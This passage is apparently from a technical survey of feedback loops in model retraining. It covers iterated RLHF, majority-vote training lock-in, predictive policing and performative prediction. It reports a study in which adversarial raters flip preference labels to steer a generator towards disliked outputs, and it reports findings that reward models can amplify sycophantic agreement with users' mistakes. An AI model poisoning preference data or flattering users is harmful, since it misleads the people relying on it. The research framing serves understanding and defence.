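Some raters may want to damage the model, for instance because a competitor pays them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds a group of such raters to the retraining loop. The average reward for real users still rises if the group's preferences correlate positively with theirs, but it can fall if the correlation is negative.

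In CIFAR-10 experiments, an attacker reversed 20% of the pairwise choices. Random reversals did limited harm, although the results varied between runs. For K = 2, the harm is limited because reversing a random 20% of choices turns a 60% preference into a 56% one, which slows the takeover but does not change the winner. Choosing which comparisons to reverse did much more damage and pushed the output towards the classes users liked least. With ten equally common classes, any given class appears in only 19% of random pairs, so an attacker who can reverse 20% of choices could reverse every comparison involving that class.

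Adding real pictures moved the class proportions back towards those of the real data rather than towards users' preferences. Real data limits how far selection can move a model in any direction, including the direction genuine users want.

### Models that learn from each other's selected output

A developer may also train on outputs that another company's users selected. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that exchange data in this way. They prove that the pair settles at a single stable point if both train on enough real data, but at that point, more human selection can make a model match its own users' preferences less closely.

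One experiment used two image generators, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool colours. Half of each model's training data was real and half was selected. The researchers then raised the share of selected pictures in the warm-colour model's data to 60%. The model's reward rose when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model. It fell when that share was the largest used in the main series of tests.

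The reversal occurred partly because some of the extra pictures came from a model with the opposite taste, so "more human selection" partly meant more selection for cool colours. Exchange between the models can also cause a reversal. In a simulation with simpler models, extra selection for the first model pushed the second in a direction that should have helped it, at every strength of connection. But when the connection was strong, the second model's reward still fell, because the effect passed back and forth between the models and changed direction along the way.

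The effect also depends on whether the models do similar work. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen language model entirely on each other's data, one to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, while its score on the other model's kind of text improved.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, found that even without human selection, models trained on different real data become more alike when they also train on one another's output. A company that keeps its own users' preferences separate may therefore still lose what made its model distinctive if its training data includes enough text or images from other companies' models.

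## Reward learning and reinforcement learning repeated over rounds

When a model trains directly on the answers people picked, a weak preference changes its outputs only a little each round. RLHF uses those picks to train a reward model, which is then used to train the assistant, and this can turn the same weak preference into a large change in a single round.

### From ratings to outputs

The reward model learns scores that reproduce the raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry rule with a sharpness of 1, an answer that beats another in a fraction q of comparisons scores ln[q/(1 − q)] higher. If raters choose the list in 60% of pairs where only one answer is a list, lists score 0.41 higher.

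The developer then trains the assistant to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the assistant as it was before this training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The ideal solution has an exact formula, in which r(y) is the score of answer y:

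new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y · e^(r(y)/β).

The odds of one answer over another therefore change by a factor of e^(reward difference/β). At β = 0.2, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 7.6, so an assistant that wrote lists in 55% of its answers now writes them in 90%. Training directly on the picks took about ten rounds to reach 90%. A stronger penalty weakens the effect, and at β = 1 the share rises only to 65%.

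Most traits are shared by many answers with different scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training multiplies the odds of such a trait by the average of e^(r/β) over answers with the trait, divided by the average over answers without it. When β is small, the highest scores dominate these averages. Suppose every paragraph scores 0.2, while 95% of lists score 0 and the other 5% score 1. Paragraphs have the higher average score, and at β = 1 training makes them more common. At β = 0.2, the few lists that score 1 raise the average for lists so much that training triples the odds of a list. A developer who compares only average scores could predict the wrong direction of change.

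Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy, and choosing from more replies increased it further. On the remaining questions, the same procedure reduced it. A single overall rate would not show that one reward model can amplify a trait on some questions and suppress it on others.

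They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI linked to ChatGPT's flattering update in 2025 came from users rating answers to their own prompts.

### Independent errors and shared shifts

Raters get tired, misread answers and change their minds. If these errors are independent and favour no particular kind of answer, their effect on the reward model shrinks as the developer collects more ratings. Collecting more ratings does not reduce the effect of a bias that many raters share.

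Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit for shared shifts caused by raters' working conditions, such as long exposure to distressing material. If a fraction f of ratings come from people in an altered state, and that state raises their chance of choosing one kind of answer by δ, the overall rate rises by f · δ, however many ratings are collected. With 20% of ratings affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.12. At β = 0.2, that difference moves an assistant from using two styles equally to using the favoured one 65% of the time.

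Correlation between raters leaves the average shift unchanged but makes it harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of a 50% rate rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, more than twice the 3-point shift in the example. Checking whether raters agree does not solve this, because raters whose judgments shift together still agree.

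These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in a real system. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for choices that drift during a work session, change across raters at the same time, or shift most on distressing topics. The arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, including a stable preference for lists.

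### How the skew returns in the next round

The retrained assistant writes the next set of candidate answers. Raters compare them, and the developer trains another reward model. Even if raters still choose the list in exactly 60% of mixed pairs, the result depends on which reference model the developer uses.

If every round starts from the original assistant and uses it as the reference, the share of lists is 90% each time. The rater skew has a large effect, but it does not build up. If the developer instead makes the latest assistant the new reference, each round multiplies the odds of a list by 7.6, and the share of lists reaches 98.6% after two rounds and 99.8% after three.

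*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses the range between these two policies. Its reference is a weighted average of log probabilities, with weight α on the latest model and 1 − α on the original. In the list example, the shift in log odds levels off at 1/(1 − α) times the shift from a single round. The long-run shift at α = 0.5 therefore equals that of two rounds with a fully updated reference, and at α = 0.9 it equals that of ten. The skew grows without limit only when α = 1.

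Chen and colleagues prove their results for a related method, Identity Preference Optimization, which scores an answer by its average chance of beating the others. If people's preferences form a consistent ranking and α = 1, the model converges to giving only the top answer. With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which pairs are compared. Drawing pairs from the current model produces more comparisons among its most common answers, which under some conditions widens the gaps between the best ones and concentrates the output further.

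Preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The model may then shift towards each answer in turn and never settle. In a symmetrical three-way cycle, an even split between the answers is always unstable when α = 1 and at least some comparisons use the current model's answers. Anchoring to a fixed reference, using a stronger penalty and taking more comparisons from a fixed source all make the loop more stable.

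Chen and colleagues checked these results on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of model answers. They iterated the formula on 4,924 tables with a consistent ranking and 118 with cycles. As α rose, concentration increased in the consistent tables and oscillation increased in those with cycles. The test used no language model, and the researchers picked a rating criterion at random for each pair of answers, which can itself create cycles. The results therefore confirm the mathematics but don't show how common cycles are among real users.

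The preference runs of Roe and colleagues favoured a fixed starting point, and so do experiments with trained models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that restarting from the base model was the most robust choice, although this left less room for improvement.

### Why the preference signal can run out

Only mixed pairs, in which one answer is a list and the other a paragraph, can reveal a preference for lists. If a fraction p of answers are lists, a random pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). About half of all pairs are mixed when lists make up 55% of answers, 18% when they make up 90%, and fewer than 3% when they make up 98.6%. The formula of Shapira and colleagues also contains the factor p(1 − p), so even a strong reward for a trait can hardly raise its share when nearly every candidate already has it.

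Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that a bias grew over repeated rounds of RLHF while quality fell. The bias grew quickly in early rounds, then more slowly as more comparisons were between two answers that both had it.

A skew stops growing when the ratings no longer provide enough signal to increase it, but this doesn't correct the skew. If 99.8% of answers are lists, 400 random pairs contain only one or two that compare a list with a non-list, so the ratings would barely change if users came to dislike lists.

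The next round depends on the starting weights. If training continues from the current weights, the assistant keeps writing lists because those weights already make them likely. After a reset, a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons has almost no information about lists, so the share of lists can fall back toward 55% and mixed pairs can reappear. Keeping old comparisons avoids this gap in the data but also preserves preferences that users may have abandoned.

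### Reward-model errors and alignment collapse

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. A real one makes mistakes, especially on kinds of answers missing from its training data, and an assistant trained to score highly will shift toward answers the reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model on the assistant's new answers is meant to correct those mistakes. In simulations with a known true reward, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that this worked increasingly well over successive rounds, though the improvement began to level off after three.

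Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, explain how the process can fail. They treat it as a game in which the assistant chooses its answers first and the reward model then fits the ratings of those answers. An assistant that took this response into account would maximise an effective reward with two terms:

effective reward of y = r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩.

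Here r(y) is the current score, and I(y) is the influence of answer y, meaning how the reward model's parameters would change if y had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g is the direction of change in those parameters that most increases the assistant's average score. The product of I(y) and g, called the steering term, measures how feedback on y would change future scores.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 8 but raters think it deserves 5. Feedback on that answer would lower its score, so its own contribution to the steering term is negative, whereas an underrated answer's would be positive. Standard RLHF leaves out the steering term and maximises only r(y), so the assistant moves toward the overrated answer. By the time retraining has lowered that answer's score, the assistant may have moved on to another answer that the new reward model overrates. Gauthier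 and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the resulting failure to reach the well-aligned solution.

The correction, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), restores the missing term with an adjustable weight. Calculating the term exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so FPO approximates it by the amount an answer's own score would change after training on that answer. This still requires knowing the answer's true value, so a more practical version uses the change in scores from the reward model's last update. If an answer's score advantage has just fallen, the reward model was probably overrating it, and FPO makes the assistant less likely to choose it.

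In a small simulation, the assistant's output was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units that kept the last 50 samples. Standard training approached the best point and then drifted away, while FPO with access to true values reached it. Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely eliminated this collapse under standard training, and keeping every past sample brought the assistant close to the best point. Increasing the number of samples kept from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Collapse in this setting thus depends on a reward model that is too simple or keeps too few past samples.

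Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for 500 steps, using a frozen copy of the model as the rater. They compared the final models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with another language model as judge. FPO with access to the rater's true preferences beat standard training by 440 questions to 256, with 121 ties. The practical version won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Every training run used the same random seed, so we can't tell from these results how much the advantage would vary between runs. We also can't tell from a comparison of final models whether standard training was getting worse over time.

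FPO corrects disagreements between the reward model and its raters. If the raters themselves favour lists or flattery, an accurate reward model will give those answers high scores, and the steering term will not remove that bias.

### Majority-vote training as a race between answers

Some reinforcement learning uses no raters. In majority-vote test-time training, a model answers an unlabelled question several times, and training rewards the samples that match the most common answer. How often the model currently gives each answer therefore determines what it learns next, much as in the majority-of-three urn. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that each answer wins. This result is the closest link so far between urn theory and the training of language models.

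Each possible answer has a logit, a number that determines its probability: the probability is proportional to e raised to the logit. At every step the model produces G samples, of which N(a) give answer a. Let f be the fraction that give the most common answer, with ties broken at random. In the simplest version, the logit of answer a changes by η · ξ(a), where η is the step size and

ξ(a) = (N(a)/G) · (1 − f) for the most common answer,

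ξ(a) = −(N(a)/G) · f for every other answer.

If eight samples contain four Bs, three Ds and one A, then f is 0.5. The logit of B rises by 0.25η, while those of D and A fall by 0.1875η and 0.0625η. If all eight samples agree, f is 1 and the logits don't change, which is another case of the training signal disappearing.

An answer with a clear lead wins most of the votes, so its lead grows. Near a tie, the votes can favour either answer, so chance decides which one gets ahead. With only two answers, G = 8 and η = 0.02, the gap between their logits grows by an average of 0.8% per step near a tie. Early votes have more effect than late ones because later growth multiplies their effect. About half of the random variation that decides which answer wins comes from the first 42 steps, and 90% from the first 140. From an exact tie, a typical run needs more than 400 steps before either answer reaches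 a probability of 95%, the level at which Hwang and colleagues count a question as locked in.

They prove that, for small steps, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately

P(Z > gap/(σ · √η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable and the gap is the initial difference between the two logits. The constant σ combines the noise from all the votes, with less weight on later ones. For two answers and G = 8, it works out at about 0.49.

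| Starting probabilities | Runner-up wins, η = 0.02 | Runner-up wins, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 28% | 40% |
| 52% and 48% | 12% | 30% |
| 55% and 45% | under 1% | 10% |
| 60% and 40% | under 1% | under 1% |

A smaller step size reduces the effect of chance, as a larger first dataset does in an urn. Dividing η by four halves the effect, as does starting an urn with four times as many balls. Later steps are as large as early ones, unlike in an accumulating urn, but the outcome is still settled early because the gap soon grows too large for a few unlucky votes to reverse.

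With more than two answers, the trailing ones almost never win if the steps are small and each logit can change independently. If several answers start close together at the top, the winner is determined as if each received a separate random bonus from a normal distribution and the highest total won.

#### The effect of shared parameters

In a real network, the logits cannot change independently, because they depend on the same parameters. A table called the kernel gives how much pushing one answer's logit moves each of the others. Suppose B and D are tied, and training keeps pushing down a less common answer, C. If C shares more parameters with D than with B, D's logit will fall too. Because of this effect, which Hwang and colleagues call spillover, the break-even point is no longer a tie, and an answer can start as the favourite but finish as the runner-up.

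Their corrected formula adds the accumulated spillover, s, to the initial gap:

P(Z > (gap + s)/(σ · √η)).

A positive s helps the initial leader, and σ now includes the noise from spillover. Reducing the step size reduces the role of chance but not s. Very small steps can therefore make the winner predictable even when it is not the initial leader.

#### Tests on multiple-choice questions

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on three Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they used 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, on which the model did not already give any answer a probability of 95% or more. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones. For the smaller Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions, so a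 switch to the runner-up would have been an improvement on those questions.

Before training, the researchers measured each question's kernel and simulated the race with that kernel held fixed. They compared the predictions with about 12,900 single-question runs. On the runs with uncertain outcomes, the simulation predicted the winner better than a statistical model fitted to the actual results using the starting probabilities. Its mean squared error was 0.057 to 0.084 lower, depending on the group of runs. The formula with spillover did almost as well as the simulation in races between two leading answers. Without spillover, the formula matched the outcomes only when the researchers set its step size to 12 to 40 times the real value.

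The predicted probabilities were less reliable than the ranking of questions by risk. They were too extreme for the two small models and not extreme enough for the 7-billion-parameter one. Questions with three close answers also need the full simulation, because the formula assumes that only two answers can win. The researchers could identify most of these cases before training.

The initial leader won less often when many questions were trained together. In sets of 64 questions that shared parameters, it won 68% of the time, close to the 67% the simulation had predicted, compared with 83% when the same questions were trained separately. Questions that settle early continue to move the shared parameters, which can change the outcome for questions that have not yet settled.

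The researchers kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps to see whether another answer could overtake a locked-in one. This did not happen for any of the 1,792 questions that had reached the 95% threshold. The result is direct evidence of lock-in under ordinary training steps, but the training was narrow. Each answer was a single letter, and there was no KL penalty to pull the model back toward its original probabilities and no reward for exploring other answers. It is not yet known whether the same law holds for long written answers.

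## Deployed models that decide which data exist

In majority-vote training, the model can still sample any answer it gives a reasonable probability. A deployed model can affect its training data more drastically, because people use its output to make decisions that determine which events are recorded. An officer who patrols one district cannot log crimes that a patrol would have found in another.

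### Patrols that record only what they find

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force with one officer and two districts. Each ball in an urn represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day, a random draw from the urn determines which district the officer patrols. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

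If crime is equally common in both districts, this process is a Pólya urn in which some draws add no ball. The final split between the districts is random, so it does not reflect their equal crime rates.

Suppose instead that a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If B has a share x of the records, the chance that the next record comes from B is

f(x) = 0.11x / [0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)].

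The feedback function has a slope of 1.1 where B's share is 0% and about 0.91 where it is 100%, so B's share converges to 100% with probability 1, even though B has only 52.4% of the crime. The function is the same as for curation from very large menus, except that crime rates take the place of people's preferences.

However, the convergence can be extremely slow. If the force trains on all its records, B's share of them rises from 50% to 90% only after the total has grown about 17 billion-fold. If the force trains each month's model only on the previous month's records, B's odds rise by 10% a month and its share reaches 90% in about two years. For districts this similar, the runaway is a practical danger mainly when the force leaves old records out of training.

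### What residents' reports change

Police also learn about crime from residents, whose calls do not depend on where the officer is. Let d be the rate at which a visit uncovers crime in a district and r the rate at which its residents report crime. Crimes found on visits have weight w, and reported crimes have weight 1 − w. The replacement matrix lists the average number of records that each kind of day adds.

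| | Added for A | Added for B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer visits A | w · d(A) + (1 − w) · r(A) | (1 − w) · r(B) |
| Officer visits B | (1 − w) · r(A) | w · d(B) + (1 − w) · r(B) |

Without reports, w is 1 and two of the four entries are zero, so a visit to one district never adds anything for the other. Reports make those entries nonzero. In the 10% and 11% example, if residents report crime at its true rate, equal weights bring B's final share down from 100% to 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. With 10% of the weight on reports, the share is 62%, and with 1% it is 91%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the error without removing it, but for similar districts even a modest weight on reports removes most of it.

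This relies on residents of both districts being equally likely to report a crime. If the districts have the same crime rate but people in B report half as often, A ends up with two-thirds of the patrols, whatever the weights. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which two prediction methods placed too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes.

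### Correcting for the chance of a visit

Suppose the officer goes to A on 90% of days, and a visit to either district uncovers a crime 10% of the time. After 1,000 days, the officer has recorded about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding each record with a probability equal to its district's share of visits. That leaves about 9 records from each district, matching their equal crime rates.

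The correction works for any split of visits. If x is B's share, the chance of adding a record from B is x · d(B) · (1 − x), and the chance of adding one from A is (1 − x) · d(A) · x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records from B and A arrive in the ratio d(B) to d(A). The feedback function then has a slope of zero, because the present share no longer affects which district the next record comes from.

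A police force can keep all its data by using the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from survey statistics, which weights each record by one divided by its chance of selection. The 90 crimes in A count as 90/0.9 = 100, and the 10 in B as 10/0.1 = 100. When the system also uses residents' reports, the correction applies only to the crimes that officers found.

Neither version can recover data from a district that the officer never visits, and very rare visits give noisy estimates. If B gets 1% of visits, the officer finds about one crime there in 1,000 days, which the correction counts as 100. The officer could also find none or two by chance, and the estimate would then be 0 or 200. The correction therefore requires some randomness in where patrols go. PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles used, ranked areas by predicted crime and sent officers to the highest-ranked ones, which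 gives every other area a visit probability of zero. The correction also can't detect when officers record a larger share of the offences they see in one district than in another.

### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn on estimates of drug use in Oakland, using data that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. The two districts with the most past records started with 609 and 379 balls and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day. Patrols allocated in proportion to these estimates would spend 56.7% of their time in the first district. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a system with limited memory.

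Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged towards sending every patrol to the first district. When reports were included at equal weight, it settled at a wrong but much less extreme split of about 60%, calculated from the matrix. The correction brought both versions close to 56.7%. The researchers found similar results without the decay, but decay should affect the timing. If each visit adds the estimated number of incidents, the average path reaches more than 90% by day 1,000 with decay and only about 70% without it.

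Researchers simulated PredPol, a predictive policing system that assumes each crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. They retrained it daily on the last 180 days of records and, unlike the real system, chose which district to patrol each day at random, in proportion to the predictions. In 300 one-year runs, the predictions varied wildly and did not settle at the correct split of crime between districts. Filtering the records centred the predictions on the correct split, although they remained noisy.

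Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found this kind of feedback even in ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simple statistics to send officers to areas with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing over that period, but its bias grew faster. The direction in which bias grows depends on the initial records. With some methods and training records, the simulation over-policed White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies of other cities had led people to expect.

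### When the data respond to the model

A prediction can change events as well as determine which ones are recorded. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In its framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, which makes it a fixed point of retraining.

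They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

(sensitivity × smoothness) / curvature < 1.

Sensitivity is how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. Smoothness here is a limit on how much a shift in the data can change the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of each training step. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. When the curvature is strong, a given shift in the data moves the best model only a little. The ratio is an upper limit on the loop's slope under replacement, so at 0.5 each round at least halves the distance to the stable model. If the ratio reaches 1, or if the loss lacks one of the required properties, retraining can fail to converge.

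In one of their examples, a stable model predicts accurately even though it has widened the gap between two groups. Without any predictions, an outcome would happen to 70% of one group and 30% of the other, 20 points either side of an even split. Each point by which a prediction differs from 50% moves the real rate a further 0.2 points in the same direction. If the model predicts rates θ points from 50%, the real rates will be 20 + 0.2θ points from 50%, and repeated retraining brings θ to 25. The model then predicts 75% and 25%, which match the real rates. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, although the model caused a fifth of the gap between the groups.

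A model that predicted 83% and 17% would have a slightly lower average squared error still, because its exaggeration would make the outcomes more extreme and so easier to predict. A developer who optimises accuracy after deployment therefore has a reason to push people's outcomes further apart. A stable model can also be wrong. For example, a patrol model that sends every officer to B is stable because it predicts no records from A, and no officers are there to make any.

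#### Thresholds and outside data

The convergence condition requires small changes in the model to cause small changes in the data. Many decisions break this rule. Suppose treatment always works, untreated patients always fall ill, and doctors treat a group of patients if its predicted risk of illness is at least 50%. Then no prediction is stable. A prediction of 100% leads to treatment and no illness, so the next model predicts 0%. Doctors then treat nobody, everyone falls ill, and the model after that predicts 100% again.

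Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice" and avoid it by choosing at random between models. In the medical example, the hospital could predict 50% half of the time and just below 50% the rest of the time. On the combined data, hardly any other prediction would do better. They prove that an approximately stable mixture exists however the data respond, provided the loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Their method for finding one needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so it suits a small risk score better than a large neural network. The mixture doesn't help the patients, half of whom still go untreated and fall ill.

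Ordinary retraining is more stable when some of the data come from a source the model cannot influence. Lee and Zrnic's *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a fixed fraction of each round's data comes from such a source, the ratio in the convergence condition shrinks by that fraction. If half the data are independent, the rest can respond to the model twice as strongly before convergence is no longer guaranteed. But if the outside source keeps changing, the stable model changes too, and retraining always lags behind it.

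### Hardt's stable signal

Neither result establishes what happens to ordinary retraining when a model's influence is strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) argues that even a weak independent signal can eventually determine what the model learns.

Consider a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Promotion increases watch time, so the prediction partly fulfils itself. Hardt assumes that

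average watch time = α · f* + β · f(t).

Here f* is a stable signal, such as the video's quality, and f(t) is the current model's prediction. The numbers α and β are the strengths of the signal and of the model's own influence. The developer fits the next model by minimising squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which usually serves to stop a model from overfitting, but here it weakens the feedback. The best new prediction is

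f(t+1) = [α · f* + β · f(t)] / (1 + δ).

The slope of this loop is β/(1 + δ). For positive feedback, the predictions converge if δ is greater than β − 1, and their limit is

α · f* / (1 + δ − β).

If α and β are the same for every video, the limit is the quality score times a constant. The feedback then changes the size of the predictions but leaves the videos ranked by quality.

Suppose two videos have quality scores of 10 and 5. If α is 0.2, quality contributes 2 minutes of watch time to the better video and 1 minute to the worse one. The first model's predictions are badly wrong, at 5 minutes for the better video and 20 for the worse one.

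| Feedback β | Penalty δ | Slope | Long-run predictions (better, worse) | Better video first ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 20 and 10 minutes | Round 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 and 1.7 minutes | Round 5 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | Both grow without limit | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 5 and 2.5 minutes | Round 7 |

At β = 0.9, retraining corrects the ranking even without a penalty, and adding one speeds up the correction. At β = 1.1 without a penalty, the initial error grows along with the predictions, so the worse video stays ahead permanently. A smaller initial error would have produced a different winner, as in other loops with a slope above 1. A penalty of 0.5 brings the slope below 1, so retraining restores the correct ranking whatever the initial error.

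In Hardt's example, clicks are 90% due to a platform's ranking and 10% due to quality, and he concludes that retraining will still settle on quality. For strong feedback he also offers normalisation, which rescales each new set of predictions to a fixed overall size. With the 90/10 split, a model that starts out unrelated to quality, at an angle of 90 degrees to it, gets within 10 degrees in at most 24 rounds. That is less than a month for a service that retrains daily, but up to 24 years for one that retrains yearly.

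The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on their own output, where human text is the stable signal. If 10% of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, a skew halves in about seven rounds. If the developer also keeps all the old data, the dataset has to grow about a thousandfold before the skew halves.

### Estimating the feedback from three models

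A developer can calculate β from three successive models, because each change in a prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, the first three predictions for the better video are 5, 6.5 and 7.85 minutes. The changes are 1.5 and 1.35 minutes, and 1.35/1.5 = 0.9. The independent part of the watch time is then 6.5 − 0.9 · 5 = 2 minutes, and the stable prediction is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 minutes. The developer can therefore calculate the stable prediction after two rounds of retraining, although the models' predictions would take dozens of rounds to approach it.

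The estimate assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime. If a school holiday adds 0.3 minutes to everyone's watch time before the second retraining, the third prediction becomes 8.15, the second change becomes 1.65, and the estimate of β rises to 1.1. The loop then looks unstable even though it is stable. Hardt notes this limitation, and it applies to most real services, where the audience and the catalogue change all the time.

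Sampling error also makes the estimate less reliable. If each retrained prediction has an independent error of 0.1 minutes, the estimate from this one video has an error of about 0.09. Averaging over many videos reduces that error, but not errors shared by all of them, such as the effect of a holiday. The method works best early, while the predictions are still changing a lot. Near the limit, the changes are much smaller than the errors, and if the predictions have stopped changing, the estimate can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero.

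### How far the reassurance goes

Predictions can be misleading even when the ranking is right. In the β = 0.9 example, the better video's long-run prediction is 20 minutes without the penalty and 3.3 with it, although its quality contributes 2 minutes. With the penalty, people actually watch for 5 minutes, so the model underestimates watch time by a third. Misleading predictions hardly matter to a platform that only ranks videos, but they matter a great deal to a lender who sets interest rates from predicted defaults or a hospital that treats patients above a fixed level of risk.

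The ranking can be wrong if the strength of the feedback differs between cases. Suppose the platform's promotion has a stronger effect on the worse video, giving it a β of 0.9, while the better video has a β of 0.5. Without a penalty, retraining converges to the wrong order, with the better video at 2/0.5 = 4 minutes and the worse one at 1/0.1 = 10. In this example, any δ above 0.3 puts the better video first, so a developer may need a larger penalty for a correct ranking than for convergence.

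The model also assumes that influence is proportional to the prediction, but many platforms promote whatever ranks first, however narrow its lead. Suppose people would watch one video for 1 minute and a better one for 2, and the top position adds 5 minutes. If the worse video starts on top, people watch it for 1 + 5 = 6 minutes and the better one for 2, so the next model keeps the same order. Dividing every prediction by 1 + δ doesn't change that order. Hardt extends the theory to some non-linear responses, but only where the best new prediction is still a linear function of the old one. A winner-takes-all display is closer to Arthur's competing technologies, and a weak stable signal does not overcome the advantage of the top position.

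Some cases have no independent signal. If α is zero, each round only multiplies the old predictions by β/(1 + δ), so their relative sizes stay the same as in the first model. Patrol records without residents' reports are worse still, because a district's crime rate affects them only through visits. Hardt's proof requires that deployment never removes any kind of case from the data entirely. A lender that rejects every applicant of a certain type violates that condition, as does a speech recogniser that drives away all speakers with a certain accent.

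Even a stable signal may not be the one the developer wants. Residents' crime reports don't depend on where police patrol, but if one district under-reports crime, a model retrained on those reports will converge to the skewed rates as reliably as it would to the true ones.

### Several predictors at once

Banks, advertisers and trading firms often train on data that their competitors' models have also influenced. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend the convergence condition to such groups. Each entry in their reflexivity matrix gives an upper limit on how far a change in one deployed model can move another model's next version, and the diagonal entries do the same for each model's effect on itself. If the matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1, simultaneous retraining converges to a single stable combination of models.

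Like traits that reinforce each other, predictors can each be stable alone but unstable together. For example, if two competing lenders' models each have an effect of 0.6 on their own next version and 0.5 on the other's, the spectral radius is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Because this is above 1, errors can grow when both models retrain, even though they would shrink if only one did.

Stability depends on how the predictors are connected as well as how strongly. If ten predictors form a ring in which each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5 and the ring is stable. An earlier condition that combines all the effects into one number gives 1.58, so it cannot guarantee stability. Convergence is slow when the radius is just below 1, and in some networks errors grow for a while before they shrink.

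When the radius is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but not every system fails. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a system in which no learning method can avoid steadily accumulating losses for a long period, because noise hides which of two distant equilibria is right. They also show that a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model lowers the matrix entries. If the lenders' losses have a curvature of 1, a penalty that adds 0.5 to it reduces the radius from 1.1 to 0.73, but it also changes the equilibrium.

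The matrix is much harder to measure in a real market than to use. A lender would need to know how its model would have changed if its competitor had deployed a different one, and a recession that affects both lenders can look like influence between them.

### A recommender retrained every month

Recommender systems combine several of these effects because they change both what people choose and which choices enter the data. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm histories. They tested eight recommenders and retrained each monthly. The adoption rate was the chance that a simulated user picked from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

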